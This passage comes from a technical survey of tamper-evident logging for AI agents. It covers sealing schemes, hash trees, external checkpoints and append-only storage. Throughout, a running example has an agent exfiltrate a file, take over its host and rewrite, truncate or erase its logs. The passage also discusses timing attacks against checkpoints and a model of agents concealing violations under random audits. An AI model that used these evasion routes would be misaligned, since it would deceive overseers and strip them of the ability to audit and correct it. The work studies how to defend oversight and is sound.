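WinSeal, Mishra and Sekar's logger, writes a sequence number into each entry and chooses the key by that number. If entry 700 is missing, the verifier sees the gap and can still check entry 701. The cores coordinate only to take the next number and can then compute their tags in parallel. Mishra and Sekar acknowledge a drawback of this tolerance, which is that a program without special rights can overload the machine so that entries disappear. They leave it to the operator to decide whether a gap counts as an attack. On a machine that runs an untrusted agent, it seems safer to treat every gap as suspicious at least until someone has explained it.

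WinSeal prepares keys in batches of 65,536 outside the kernel and copies them into it, so roughly a megabyte of future keys is in memory at any time. This is less than KennyLoggings holds but far more than QuickLog2 does. WinSeal sends the verifier the random starting value for the next batch inside the log itself, which is convenient but safe only if the agent can't read the log stream as the host writes it.

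### Measuring the delay

WinSeal is also designed to send entries off the machine quickly, which would limit what an agent can destroy. Mishra and Sekar first measured how long other loggers take to write an entry to the log. Under heavy load, auditd and another common logger, sysdig, took between 1 and 10 seconds. This is much longer than Paccagnella and colleagues' upper figure of 250 milliseconds, probably because the queues had more time to grow.

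eAudit kept up with the heavy load and took around 100 milliseconds. On a nearly idle machine, however, its delay averaged close to 10 seconds, and in a few cases it approached 100. Each core has a private buffer that only that core checks. When a core has nothing to do, its last few entries stay there until it becomes active again.

This may be common on an agent's machine, which often has little to do while it waits for the model's next reply and then runs a burst of commands. A logger that performs well in a stress test could still leave the last entries of each burst waiting during the pause that follows.

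To judge which logging delays are dangerous, Mishra and Sekar collected 15 recent, public programs that exploit Linux flaws to gain administrator rights. The fastest three took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds, including the time to stop the logger. All three would finish before auditd, sysdig or eAudit had written the relevant entries to the log.

WinSeal lets active cores empty the buffers of idle ones, and a background program does the same when the whole machine is idle. WinSeal sends the entries to a remote server that accepts additions but no changes. This reduces the typical delay to between 0.7 and 5 milliseconds, with a maximum below 10. If an exploit took 8 milliseconds and the delay was 5, the agent could not alter the record of the first 3 milliseconds. It could destroy the rest, but the tags would reveal that entries were missing.

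On the same 12-core desktop machine, WinSeal's total overhead was 9.5 per cent with fast transfer alone and 15 per cent with sealing as well. The delay stays short only while the network connection works. If the connection drops for a minute, a minute of entries accumulates on the host, and only the tags protect them. WinSeal runs on an ordinary current Linux system, whereas KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 each support one old kernel version.

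### SealFS: stored random keys

Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz (2021), in *SealFS*, avoid key evolution altogether. Before the machine goes into service, the administrator generates a long file of random data, the keystream, and copies it to a USB drive. The drive then goes into a safe. For each write to a log, SealFS does the following:

1. Add the data to the end of the log file.
2. Read the next unused piece of the keystream and overwrite that piece on disk with new random data.
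3. Use the piece as the key for an HMAC tag over the data, the log's identity, and the positions in the log and the keystream.
4. Erase the piece from memory and save the tag in a separate file.

After a takeover, the agent finds only unused pieces of the keystream. The pieces are random and independent, so the agent can't use them to work out the ones SealFS has already used. SealFS has no key update, so it doesn't need to assume that nobody can reverse one. A verifier can also check entry 300 by going directly to its place in the keystream, without first deriving 299 keys. If a single key leaks, the agent can forge one write, whereas a leaked key in an evolving chain exposes every later entry.

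The main drawback of SealFS is the storage its keys need. Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz argue that storage is now cheap, pricing a 32-gigabyte USB drive at under five dollars. If each write uses a 32-byte key, the drive holds a billion keys, which would last the agent in the running example more than 31 years. A log of system calls at 96,000 entries per second would use up the keys in under three hours, so SealFS suits a harness's log much better than a full record of the kernel's activity.

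Secure erasure is also harder than with a short key in memory. Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz call it arguably the weakest point of their system, because it is hard to guarantee that modern storage hardware has destroyed old data. A drive may write the new random data to a different physical location and leave the old data intact, and an agent with full control of the machine might be able to recover it. A disk backup causes the same problem, because it contains every key that was unused at the time.

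SealFS runs on top of an ordinary file system, so existing programs can use it without changes. It seals data when a program writes to the file, so it can't protect an entry that is still waiting in auditd's queue or in the harness's own memory. If the harness writes each entry immediately, almost nothing is exposed. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* adapts the design for software that monitors robots and uses a separate hardware security module to generate the keystream.

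### Sealing in the Linux system journal

Many Linux machines already have software that can also do forward-secure sealing. The system journal in systemd, which starts and manages services, can seal its files with a key that changes every 15 minutes by default. The administrator creates a pair of keys, leaves the sealing key on the host and stores the verification key elsewhere.

One interval is a long time for an agent. If an interval began at the start of the running example, the key would have changed once before the takeover, at entry 900. The email in entry 300 would be protected, but the agent could rewrite entries 901 to 1,230, which cover its whole search for a way to gain control. An administrator can shorten the interval, but this uses more processor time.

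Journald's log sealing also failed to protect older entries. *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald* (Dörre and Ottenhues, 2023) describes vulnerabilities that let an attacker change old entries in a sealed file without the verification tool reporting an error. An attacker could also cut off the end of a sealed file and resume sealing without detection, or hide sealed messages from some views of the log.

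Dörre and Ottenhues attribute the flaws to a mismatch between how the journal used its cryptographic building blocks and the model in which cryptographers had analysed them. Hartung's attacks, by contrast, broke the schemes themselves. The public vulnerability database has three entries for the findings, all for systemd 253. According to each entry, the maintainers reportedly denied that any of the findings was a security vulnerability.

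An operator who wants to rely on this feature should test the installed version. A simple first test is to shorten a copy of a sealed journal file and check whether the verification tool reports an error.

### Agents that act at machine speed

A language model may need several seconds to generate its next step, but a program that it writes or downloads runs at full processor speed. An 8-millisecond exploit fits easily between two entries of a harness that logs once per second. If the harness seals entry 1,230, with the full command, before starting the program, the verifier can see how the takeover began. If it seals the entry only after the program finishes, the agent may already control the logger by then.

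The detailed record of what the program did has to come from the kernel, and the measurements support sealing each entry as the kernel creates it. Even WinSeal's short delay is too long to protect the record of an exploit's last few milliseconds. Sending entries quickly to another machine is still useful, because sealing can't restore entries that an agent has deleted.

An agent can cause heavy load without any bad intent. Compiling a large program is an ordinary job for a coding agent, and QuickLog2 lost nearly a third of its log data during a compilation of the Linux kernel. An operator should therefore measure lost entries during the agent's normal work before relying on a logger.

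These studies used server benchmarks and known exploits, not language-model agents. An agent might watch the machine and wait until the logger is slow or dropping entries, and a fixed benchmark can't measure how well a logger would handle this. Nitro's detection tests replayed known attacks, so they also provide little evidence about an agent that adapts to the logger.

The kernel may also never create an entry for a critical step in an attack. Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues found that recent audit systems designed to withstand attackers who compromise the operating system logged so inefficiently that they generated no entries for the vast majority of attack events. Low overhead and few lost entries are of limited use if they come from logging only a small set of system calls. Nitro, for instance, monitors 68 system calls, and an exploit that relies on others would leave gaps that no tag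 can reveal.

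## Tests of hash trees and outside checkpoints on agent records

Forward-secure tags work only if the host erases every old key and the verifier protects the first one. A checkpoint stored where the agent can't reach it doesn't depend on secret keys, so it works even if the agent read the logger's key as soon as it started running. Such an agent can forge every tag, but it can't find a different log that matches the hash already stored in the checkpoint.

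The latest hash in a chain can serve as a checkpoint, but to check one entry against it, a verifier also needs every later entry. That is slow for a long log, and a problem if the verifier shouldn't see most of the entries. A hash tree avoids both problems.

### One root for many entries

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give exact rules for such a tree. Their system keeps public logs of the certificates that identify websites, but the tree works for any kind of entry. It hashes single entries and pairs of hashes differently:

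leaf = hash(0, entry)  
node = hash(1, left, right)

A log with four entries gives this tree:

a = hash(0, "opened file")  
b = hash(0, "emailed file")  
c = hash(0, "closed file")  
d = hash(0, "wrote report")  
g = hash(1, a, b)  
h = hash(1, c, d)  
root = hash(1, g, h)

The root depends on all four entries. If somebody changes "emailed file", then b, g and the root all change. The 0 and 1 at the start distinguish entries from pairs. Without them, an attacker could present the hashes a and b, written one after the other, as a single log entry.

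To prove that "emailed file" is in the log, the host sends the verifier that entry and the hashes a and h, but not the other three entries. The verifier computes b from the entry, g from a and b, and the root from g and h. If the root equals the checkpoint, the entry was in the log when the host sent the checkpoint.

A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose the verifier has a checkpoint with the root hash(1, g, c), from when the log had three entries. The host now sends g, c and d. The verifier first checks that hash(1, g, c) equals the old root, then that hash(1, g, hash(1, c, d)) equals the new root. Both calculations use the same g and c, so the first three entries are the same in both logs.

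These proofs stay short because doubling the log adds only about one hash to each. For entry 300 in a log of 1,230 entries, the inclusion proof has 11 hashes, or 352 bytes with SHA-256.

Crosby and Wallach introduced nearly the same structure, which they called a history tree, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. Their prototype held 80 million events and needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that any one of them was in the log, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. It handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other machines did the signing. Yağız and colleagues measured over 130,000 entries per second with a simpler tree in Python, so hashing is unlikely to slow an agent down.

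Crosby and Wallach assume a logging host that may be dishonest from the first entry. Programs that send it events get a signed root in return and pass it to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. The auditors demand inclusion and consistency proofs. If the host is honest until a takeover, nobody needs to check that new entries were added. Auditors still have to check that each root extends the last, because an agent could return to an old state and continue from there.

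The host can also use the history tree to prove that a list of search results is complete. The program that writes an entry can flag it, for example as an email to an outside address. Each node carries the flag if anything below it does, and the hashes cover the flags. When an auditor asks for all outside emails, the host can return entry 300 and prove that the rest of the tree contains no flagged entries. Like Hartung's numbered categories, this depends on entries being labeled correctly when they are written.

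### Two versions of one log

A captured host can equivocate, which means giving different readers different versions of the log. Suppose the host in the running example used a hash tree without secret keys, and its last checkpoint covered the first 1,000 entries. After the takeover, the agent writes two versions of the later entries. It gives the operator one with 230 entries of ordinary file work and the customer one in which an outsider breaks in. Both versions start with the genuine first 1,000 entries, so both match the checkpoint and have valid consistency proofs.

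Neither reader can detect this alone. If they compare roots, they find two different ones for a log of 1,230 entries, which is impossible for a single log. If one version is longer, they can ask the host to prove that it extends the shorter one, and the host will fail. The comparison shows that the host gave at least one reader a false log, but not which version is true, and after a takeover both may be false.

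Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors exchange the roots they receive, or that the host publish each root where everyone sees the same one. Laurie and colleagues leave such comparisons out of their specification and therefore say that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. An operator who is the only reader of a log doesn't face the problem of a host giving different roots to different readers.

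### Choosing when to send a checkpoint

Suppose the host in the running example sends a checkpoint after every 500 entries. The first checkpoint, at entry 500, covers the record of the email in entry 300, and the second is sent at entry 1,000. The agent takes over after entry 1,230, so no checkpoint covers the last 230 entries before the takeover. Those entries span almost four minutes and probably include the agent's search for a way to gain control.

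Those entries need other protection. If each has a tag made with its own key, which is then erased, the agent can't alter any of them, and Ma and Tsudik's running tag would also reveal their removal. With only a tree or chain, the agent can replace all 230 entries and then, at entry 1,500, send a checkpoint that matches the false version.

A checkpoint should include the number of entries as well as the hash. The design in *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) authenticates both, so a verifier can detect a log that is too short by comparing its length with the number in the checkpoint. It makes a new checkpoint at every iteration of the agent's loop, so checkpoints leave at most one iteration of entries uncovered.

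An agent that knows the schedule could send the email at entry 1,001 and try to take over before entry 1,500, leaving no checkpoint that covers either act. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, proposes a remedy that would work here. Routine events wait for the next batch, while data transfers, privilege changes and calls to external tools can get a checkpoint at once. If the host sends that checkpoint before it carries out the action, the agent can't use the action to block the checkpoint.

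The agent might also block the network. The host could then refuse further tool calls until someone outside confirms the latest checkpoint, but this would also stop the agent's work during ordinary outages.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these ideas on agent records in September 2026. Their recorder, about 1,500 lines of Python, works in four steps:

1. It intercepts each tool call and stores a record with the hash of the previous record.
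2. After every 100 events, it builds a hash tree over them, with root M(t).
3. It links this batch to the one before: R(t) = hash(M(t), R(t−1)).
4. It signs a transaction containing R(t) and sends it to a small program on a public blockchain, which stores the 32-byte value and a pointer to the previous one.

The link in step 3 reveals a missing batch, because the next batch's value depends on the missing one. The full content of each event stays off the blockchain and can be encrypted.

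The researchers compared five configurations, each adding one layer. They generated artificial runs of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tool calls in eight categories, such as shell commands, database queries and delegation. About 15 per cent of the calls overlapped in time. They repeated the timing tests 30 times on an Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The table shows the results for 10,000 events.

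| Configuration | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 31 µs | 272 |
| Structured fields in a binary format | 6.0 µs | 10 µs | 476 |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 77 µs | 477 |
| With hash tree | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| With blockchain checkpoint | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 |

Bindschaedler and colleagues say the full system adds 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to each event, but by their measurements these are totals, and the increase over the plain log is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Either time is tiny compared with how long a tool call takes.

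The 99th percentile matters more for security. Every hundredth event triggers a new tree and a signature, which together take about 30 milliseconds before anything reaches the network. The fastest exploit in Mishra and Sekar's collection took 8 milliseconds, so an agent could take over the host while it was still preparing the checkpoint.

The researchers also replayed five recorded SWE-agent runs with 38 events in total. A plain log took 2.4 microseconds per event, and the full system added about 14 more. These runs had no approvals or delegation, and all 38 events wouldn't fill one normal batch, so the test is weak evidence about long runs.

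To estimate the cost of checkpoints, the researchers measured the computation used by 100 transactions on a test network and multiplied it by assumed fees and an ether price of 2,500 dollars. The table compares Ethereum with a layer-2 network, a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. It also shows how many entries each checkpoint interval would leave uncovered in the running example if every checkpoint arrived instantly.

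| Entries per checkpoint | Uncovered at the takeover | Layer-2 cost per 100,000 entries | Ethereum cost per 100,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 50 | 30 | $4.59 | $13,770 |
| 100 | 30 | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 500 | 230 | $0.46 | $1,377 |
| 1,000 | 230 | $0.23 | $689 |

The running example happens to favor some checkpoint intervals. With a checkpoint every 1,000 entries, a takeover just before entry 2,000 would leave 999 entries uncovered. At one entry per second, 100,000 entries take about 28 hours, so even the shortest interval would cost roughly 20 dollars a day on the layer-2 network, though fees vary. An agent that works in bursts could leave a half-full batch waiting for an hour, which a timer that also sends partial batches would prevent.

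Another experiment tested how well investigators could search the records. The researchers planted failures in artificial logs and compared structured queries with text searches of the plain log. A text search for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while the structured query returned just that one. The researchers wrote the failures and the questions themselves, and they didn't compare the recorder with an established audit product.

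### What the 90 per cent figure means

The researchers tested tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events by editing, deleting or reordering events, or by creating a second branch. The verifier raised no false alarms.

| Kind of tampering | No hashes | Hash chain | With hash tree | With blockchain checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
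| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second branch | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain reached 90 per cent detection only because the simulated attacker didn't recompute the later hashes, and it still missed changes to the last event. The tree appears to catch those changes because an altered final event no longer matches the leaf stored when its batch closed. But this works only if the attacker leaves the stored leaves and roots unchanged.

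An agent that controls the host would also change the hash trees stored there. In the running example, it replaces entry 300 and recomputes the chain. It then rebuilds the trees for the ten batches from entry 201 to entry 1,200, along with the values that link them. None of this requires a secret, and at the prototype's speeds it would take less than a tenth of a second. Against this agent, a tree kept only on the host adds no protection beyond the chain's, and presumably neither would detect any edits.

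The local tree's perfect score also depends on the length of the test log. The log had 10,000 events in batches of 100, so every event was in a finished batch. In the running example, entries 1,201 to 1,230 are in an unfinished batch that has no tree yet, so even a careless edit to the last entry would go unnoticed.

Of the two layers, the blockchain checkpoint defeats an attacker who recomputes everything, because the rebuilt roots don't match the published ones. The edit, delete and reorder tests couldn't show this because the local tree already scored 100 per cent on them. Only the test with a second branch showed a difference between the two layers. Useful further tests would include an attacker who rebuilds the chain and trees, and a takeover in the middle of a batch.

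The tree's main benefits are smaller checkpoints and short proofs for outsiders. One 32-byte value covers 100 events, and a reader can check one event without seeing the others.

Microsoft accepts the weaker protection for its agent governance software. Its design record, *Merkle Chain for Audit Tamper Evidence*, describes a hash chain that stays on the host. Microsoft rejected blockchain designs as too slow and complex, and acknowledges that its own design has no defence against someone who replaces the whole chain.

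### Three draft formats for agent records

Several people have proposed standard formats for agent records as Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the IETF. The three below are individual proposals, not IETF standards, and expire in February or March 2027 unless renewed.

| Draft | Where the signing key is | Whether the key evolves | Whether a checkpoint leaves the host |
|---|---|---|---|
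| Agent Audit Trail (Sharif) | With the agent, or with a separate recorder at higher trust levels | Not required | Recommended at the end of a session; outside timestamps optional |
| AIVS (Stone) | In a local file | No | No |
| Agent Action Receipts (Sahu) | With a program beside the agent that enforces policy | No | Only if the operator needs to detect truncation |

Sharif's August 2026 revision of Agent Audit Trail recommends that a component other than the agent write the records at higher trust levels, but that component may be another process on the same machine. The revision also recommends storing a hash of the whole session in a separate append-only system. The host computes that hash only when the session closes. In the running example, the hash wouldn't exist yet at the takeover, and the agent would later compute it over whatever log it had written.

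The optional timestamps are more useful. An outside service signs the time at which it receives the hash of a record. If the agent rewrites entry 300 after the takeover, it can get a new timestamp, but the time will be more than fifteen minutes too late. The verifier must require timestamps, or the agent can leave them out. Sharif estimates that each request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds and recommends sending records in batches.

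Agent Audit Trail's method for deleting personal data creates another weakness. The host replaces a record with a "tombstone", which contains the original record's hash so that verifiers accept the break in the chain. Sharif doesn't require anybody to sign the deletion. An agent could therefore turn entry 300 into a tombstone that cites privacy law. No later hash would change, so a checkpoint at entry 500 would still match. The reader would learn that somebody had deleted a tool call, but not what the call did. Requiring a signature from a person whose key isn't on the host would prevent this.

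*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) packs a session's log, an optional signature and a verification program into one file. The signing key is in a local file that only its owner can read, which gives no protection if the agent runs under the same account. The larger problem is that each hash covers the tool's name, the time and the cost, but not the tool's inputs and outputs, which are left out so that software can shorten or redact them later. The agent could therefore change the email's recipient and attachment in entry 300 without changing any hash, and a checkpoint wouldn't reveal the change.

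According to Stone, the format proves exactly which JavaScript an agent ran, but the chain includes neither the code nor its hash. The bundled verification program also comes from the machine under suspicion, so an agent that controls the machine could make the program report success. Stone offers a separate copy, which is safer. Stone also warns that an agent that controls its own logging can invent a consistent chain, and advises isolating the logger.

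*Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) describes separately signed records, each containing the action's parameters and a hash of the previous record's exact bytes. Sahu acknowledges that someone with a stolen key can re-sign records and that the records alone can't reveal truncation. To detect it, operators must keep a signed count and hash elsewhere. The draft doesn't require this of everyone because some intended users have no network connection.

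Key evolution helps most on disconnected machines, since Schneier and Kelsey designed it for hosts that can't reach a trusted server. A host could keep Sahu's record format and replace the permanent key with forward-secure signatures. Under all three drafts as written, an operator can comply fully and still have a log in which the agent can rewrite entry 300 after the takeover.

### Who keeps the checkpoint

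A checkpoint shows that a particular log existed by the time somebody outside received its hash. As Brömme points out, it doesn't show when the events happened or whether the entries were true, and a compromised logger can submit a harmless substitute for the real log. If the same people run an append-only log on the same systems, the reader also has to trust them.

| Keeper | What the verifier must trust | What can happen otherwise |
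|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The auditor keeps the original hash | Auditor and operator agree on a new history |
| Timestamping service | Its clock and its signing key | It gives a new hash an old date |
| Transparency log (a public append-only log) | It shows every reader the same entries | Different readers see different histories |
| Public blockchain | The network keeps running and doesn't reverse old transactions | New checkpoints are late, or old ones disappear |

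A transparency log needs less trust if independent witnesses sign its root before readers accept it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) uses such a log for receipts from the services an agent calls. In the running example, the mail provider would sign a receipt containing hashes of the request and the result, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it. Taking over its own host would not give the agent the provider's key.

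Most of the other receipt schemes that Figuera surveyed keep the signing key on the operator's side. The proposed scheme works only if the provider takes part, and Figuera acknowledges that services have no reason to do so today. The scheme also requires at least one of the services the agent calls to be honest.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain is the only one of these options that lets two organisations settle a dispute without agreeing beforehand on whom to trust. However, the reader still has to learn from somewhere which blockchain account belongs to the host, and needs the original records as well as the hash. Many layer-2 networks also depend on one operator to order transactions, although users can submit theirs directly to Ethereum if that operator refuses them.

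If the agent is the only threat, the keeper only has to be out of its reach. A small server run by an auditor, with credentials that aren't stored anywhere on the agent's host, is enough and costs almost nothing. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves consider simpler methods sufficient for internal audits, and possibly better when two organisations have already agreed on an auditor. A blockchain becomes useful when the reader also distrusts the operator and the two share no auditor.

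Somebody also has to make the comparison. Crosby and Wallach note that if a host can predict that nobody will check a root, it can freely tamper with the entries under it. If auditors check a random selection of roots, they are very likely to detect regular tampering. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest paying for such checks with a deposit that the operator loses to anyone who proves tampering, but they haven't built this.

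## Tests of storage and hardware the host cannot rewrite

In the running example, a tag or a checkpoint can show that the agent overwrote entry 300. But recovering the outside address and the confidential file's name requires a copy in a tamper-preventing store, which blocks such changes.

### When detection has no consequence

*Auditable Agents* splits the verdict of an audit into five parts: the action, its context, whether it broke a stated policy, who was responsible, and what protects the record. If a field that the policy check needs is missing, the check is undecidable. This happens when the tag on entry 300 is wrong, because the verifier can prove that the entry was damaged but has no action to check against the policy. The tag also doesn't show who or what caused the damage, since an agent, an administrator and a faulty disk can all leave the same mismatch.

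Someone also has to respond when verification fails. Suppose the operator would permanently shut down the agent over the email, but would treat an unreadable log as a technical fault and restart the machine. After the takeover, the agent's best option is to destroy all 1,230 entries. It doesn't need to forge any tags, because it isn't trying to pass verification. The verifier reports a failure, as the proofs guarantee, but the operator restarts the machine and the agent resumes its work.

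Human intruders often attack logs too. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) cites reports that 72 per cent of incident responders have come across tampered logs. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) gives the same figure as a share of investigations, which would be a much stronger finding. *CUSTOS* argues that reliable detection puts an intruder in a "lose-lose" situation, because investigators can read the log if it is left alone, and erasing it sets off an alarm. The alarm is a real loss for a person whose access ends when it goes off, but not for an agent that the operator simply restarts.

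### A model of audits and concealment

In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) analyse this choice with an economic model. The agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and decides how much to conceal an unauthorised one, for instance by rewriting a command history. The provider commits in advance to choosing audits at random, with odds the agent knows. It also sets the agent's training objective, including the penalty for a violation detected by an audit. The agent picks whatever is best for itself.

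Here is an example with invented numbers. The authorised action is worth 0 and the penalty is 20. Hiding a violation lowers the agent's payoff by 3 and cuts the chance that an audit finds it from 100 to 10 per cent. One agent would gain 10 from the violation and another 3.5. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

| Choice | 10% of runs audited | 50% of runs audited |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 10, not hidden | 8 | 0 |
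| Gain of 10, hidden | 6.8 | 6 |
| Gain of 3.5, not hidden | 1.5 | −6.5 |
| Gain of 3.5, hidden | 0.3 | −0.5 |

Both agents violate openly when audits are rare. When the provider audits five times as often, the second agent stops violating, but the first starts to hide its violations, and its chance of getting caught falls from 10 per cent to 5. Gans and Holden prove the general result that stronger auditing deters some violations and makes the remaining ones better concealed, so the share of violators that audits catch can fall. A persistent violator can also do more harm to third parties.

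A larger penalty can make up for rare audits. With a penalty of 1,000, the first agent would behave even if the provider audited only 10 per cent of runs, because a 1 per cent chance of detection would mean an expected penalty of 10. But if the agent could erase all the evidence by giving up the same 3, it would still gain 7 from the violation, whatever the penalty and however frequent the audits. Gans and Holden find that rare audits deter every type of agent if the evidence survives concealment, the agent can't learn beforehand which runs the provider will audit, and the provider can set the penalty as high as necessary. Where evidence is easy to erase, the provider has to make violations less rewarding, for example by giving credit for stopping, or make concealment harder.

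This is a model, not a measurement of how agents behave. Gans and Holden name two ways a real agent may differ from it. The agent may lose nothing by concealment, since it uses the provider's computers, and a penalty in the training objective may not change how the trained agent ranks its options.

Forward integrity helps in the model only if the provider penalises destroying a log as heavily as the worst act it could have recorded. An agent would then gain nothing by erasing the log to hide what it did. But ordinary crashes can also make a log fail verification, so this rule would punish honest agents for machine faults. If a copy of the log survives, the operator can read what happened instead of guessing.

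### Sending entries to a remote collector

The simplest copy that the host cannot rewrite is kept on another machine, a collector, which lets the host add entries but not change or delete them. How well this works depends on whether the host waits for the collector to confirm each entry before carrying out the action it records.

Waiting for each record to be stored is too slow for a full record of system calls. Ahmad and colleagues measured about 90 microseconds to write a single 512-byte block to a drive over USB 3.0. At that speed, storing one second's events from Mishra and Sekar's simulated mail server one by one would take nearly nine seconds. Writing 2,000 blocks together took 4.4 milliseconds, about 40 times the throughput. Networks are usually slower than the drive. *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee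 and colleagues, 2023) found that even messages that never left the test computer took 31 microseconds each. That allows about 32,000 messages per second, but the Memcached database made more than 66,000 system calls per second on every core.

Loggers therefore send entries in batches, and Ahmad and colleagues report that existing systems often wait tens of seconds between batches. WinSeal cut the usual delay to a few milliseconds, but it still lets an action go ahead before its log entry is sent.

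A harness produces far fewer entries. At one per second, the host can send each entry to the collector, wait for confirmation and only then run the tool. A 50-millisecond round trip would add 5 per cent to a one-second step. In the running example, the collector would have entry 300 before the email left the machine, and entry 1,230 before the exploit started. Most operators of connected agents could do this today with ordinary software.

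Keeping the collector out of the agent's reach is harder. After the takeover, the agent can use every credential on the host. If the host's credential for the collector only permits additions, the agent can send false entries but can't remove old ones. If an administrator has logged in to the collector from the same host, or the same company password works on both machines, the agent may be able to delete all the collector's records.

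*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) works through a similar case with a hypothetical purchasing agent. An internal audit team checks the agent using the provider's logs, but an operator with access to the provider's host can rewrite those logs undetected. Inclusion and consistency proofs would reveal any rewrite, but the verifier would still need a copy outside that operator's control to recover the original entries.

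The agent can also cut the network connection. The collector keeps the entries it has already received, and if the host normally sends at least one a minute, a gap can trigger an alarm. An ordinary outage can also trigger it, so the operator has to decide in advance what happens in that case.

### Write-once storage

A write-once store prevents anyone, even its owner, from deleting or overwriting data. The older kind is a physical drive. Ahmad and colleagues measured how long a full buffer of log entries took to save on an ordinary fast drive, two write-once drives, and their own device.

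| Storage | 1 MB of entries | 10 MB of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once USB 2.0 drive | 128 ms | 1,392 ms |
| Write-once SD card | 24 ms | 228 ms |
| Ordinary solid-state drive over USB 3.0 | 4 ms | 46 ms |
| HardLog device | 6 ms | 57 ms |

Write-once drives are designed for archiving rather than speed, and someone has to replace them by hand when they fill up. An administrator working remotely must read the drive through the host's operating system. After a takeover, that system could return a fake log, and the drive has no mechanism for verifying its actual contents to the administrator.

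Cloud storage avoids the physical work. Several providers offer a retention lock that blocks deletion of an object before a set date. An entry is protected once its upload finishes, so the delay is the same as with any remote collector. The verifier has to trust the provider to enforce the lock.

The lock's settings determine whether it would stop an agent. Some services have a weaker mode that lets accounts with special permission lift the lock, and agents that manage cloud infrastructure may have that permission. The operator should therefore use the mode in which nobody in the company can shorten the retention period, under an account whose credentials never reach the agent's host. The operator should also find out what happens to locked data if someone closes the account or stops paying.

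A lock that protects existing objects may still allow new ones. If the service keeps several versions under one name, the agent could upload a harmless-looking version of entry 300 without changing the original. A verifier who downloads the latest version would read the false one. The verifier can avoid this by requesting the version that arrived first.

### HardLog, an append-only device

HardLog stores the log on a small separate computer attached to the host. The device writes each entry it receives at the next free position. It deletes entries only on a signed command from a remote administrator, sent over an encrypted connection. The prototype used a hobbyist development board and a solid-state drive, and its parts cost $120.

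Ahmad and colleagues divided the 44 system calls they monitor into two groups so that the host doesn't have to pause at every call. Eleven are critical because attackers commonly use them to run code or change permissions. When a program makes one of these calls, the host sends the call's log entry and everything else in its buffer to the device, and waits for confirmation before letting the call proceed. The other 33, such as those that open a file or send data over the network, proceed immediately, and the host sends their log entries within a fixed time limit.

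The limit comes from a simple calculation:

longest delay = 2t + c

Here t is the time to send a full buffer, and c is the time to interrupt other work. The factor of 2 covers an entry that arrives just after the host starts sending the previous buffer. With a 1-megabyte buffer, t is about 6 milliseconds. Ahmad and colleagues ran 12 threads that generated entries as fast as they could, repeated the test 1,000 times, and never saw a delay above 15 milliseconds. With a 10-megabyte buffer, the longest delay was 83 milliseconds. Everyday programs such as Firefox and Redis ran 6.3 per cent slower on average with the smaller buffer.

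If the agent takes over by starting a program, the device already has the record of that start, and of everything before it, when the program runs. If the takeover happens through one of the 33 other calls, up to 15 milliseconds of entries may be lost. Ahmad and colleagues considered this harmless because the exploits they examined took hundreds of milliseconds. Gandhi and colleagues disagree because, on their machine, about 5 milliseconds were enough to load a small piece of code into the kernel and overwrite a known location in memory. Mishra and Sekar's fastest exploit would also have finished within HardLog's limit, so the criticism seems fair.

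The device also contains only what the host logged. Gandhi and colleagues compared seven sets of logging rules with the system calls in 164 public kernel exploits. The rules from academic systems, including HardLog, did best, but on average they covered 15.4 per cent of an exploit's calls, and they missed 11 exploits entirely. Five of the seven sets entirely missed more than 40 per cent of the exploits.

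An agent with administrator rights on the host still can't delete entries from the device, because it lacks the administrator's private key. That key must stay off every machine the agent can reach. But the administrator's connection to the device runs through the host, so the agent can block it and delay the investigation until someone recovers the machine. The design also does not address physical attacks.

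Even before a takeover, an agent could fill the device. The host would then pause any program that tried to create a new entry until the administrator freed some space. No earlier entry would be lost, but the machine would stop working. Ahmad and colleagues expect at most a gigabyte of logs a day, and at that rate a 64-gigabyte device would take two months to fill. At the full speed of the prototype's connection, about 240 megabytes per second, it would fill in under five minutes.

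HardLog remains a research prototype. Ahmad and colleagues published its code, and the owner of the repository made it read-only in August 2025.

### Loggers in isolated processor environments

Many processors can set aside an area that the operating system can't read or change. A logger inside such an area needs no separate device, and it can keep a permanent signing key because the agent can't extract the key even with kernel control.

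Custos uses Intel's version, SGX, whose protected areas are called enclaves. The enclave updates a running hash for each entry, which is fast enough for the logger to handle more than a million entries per second. The enclave signs the hash only when an auditor asks for the log. On a network of 100 hosts, Custos slowed demanding programs by 2 to 7 per cent and added 3 per cent to network traffic.

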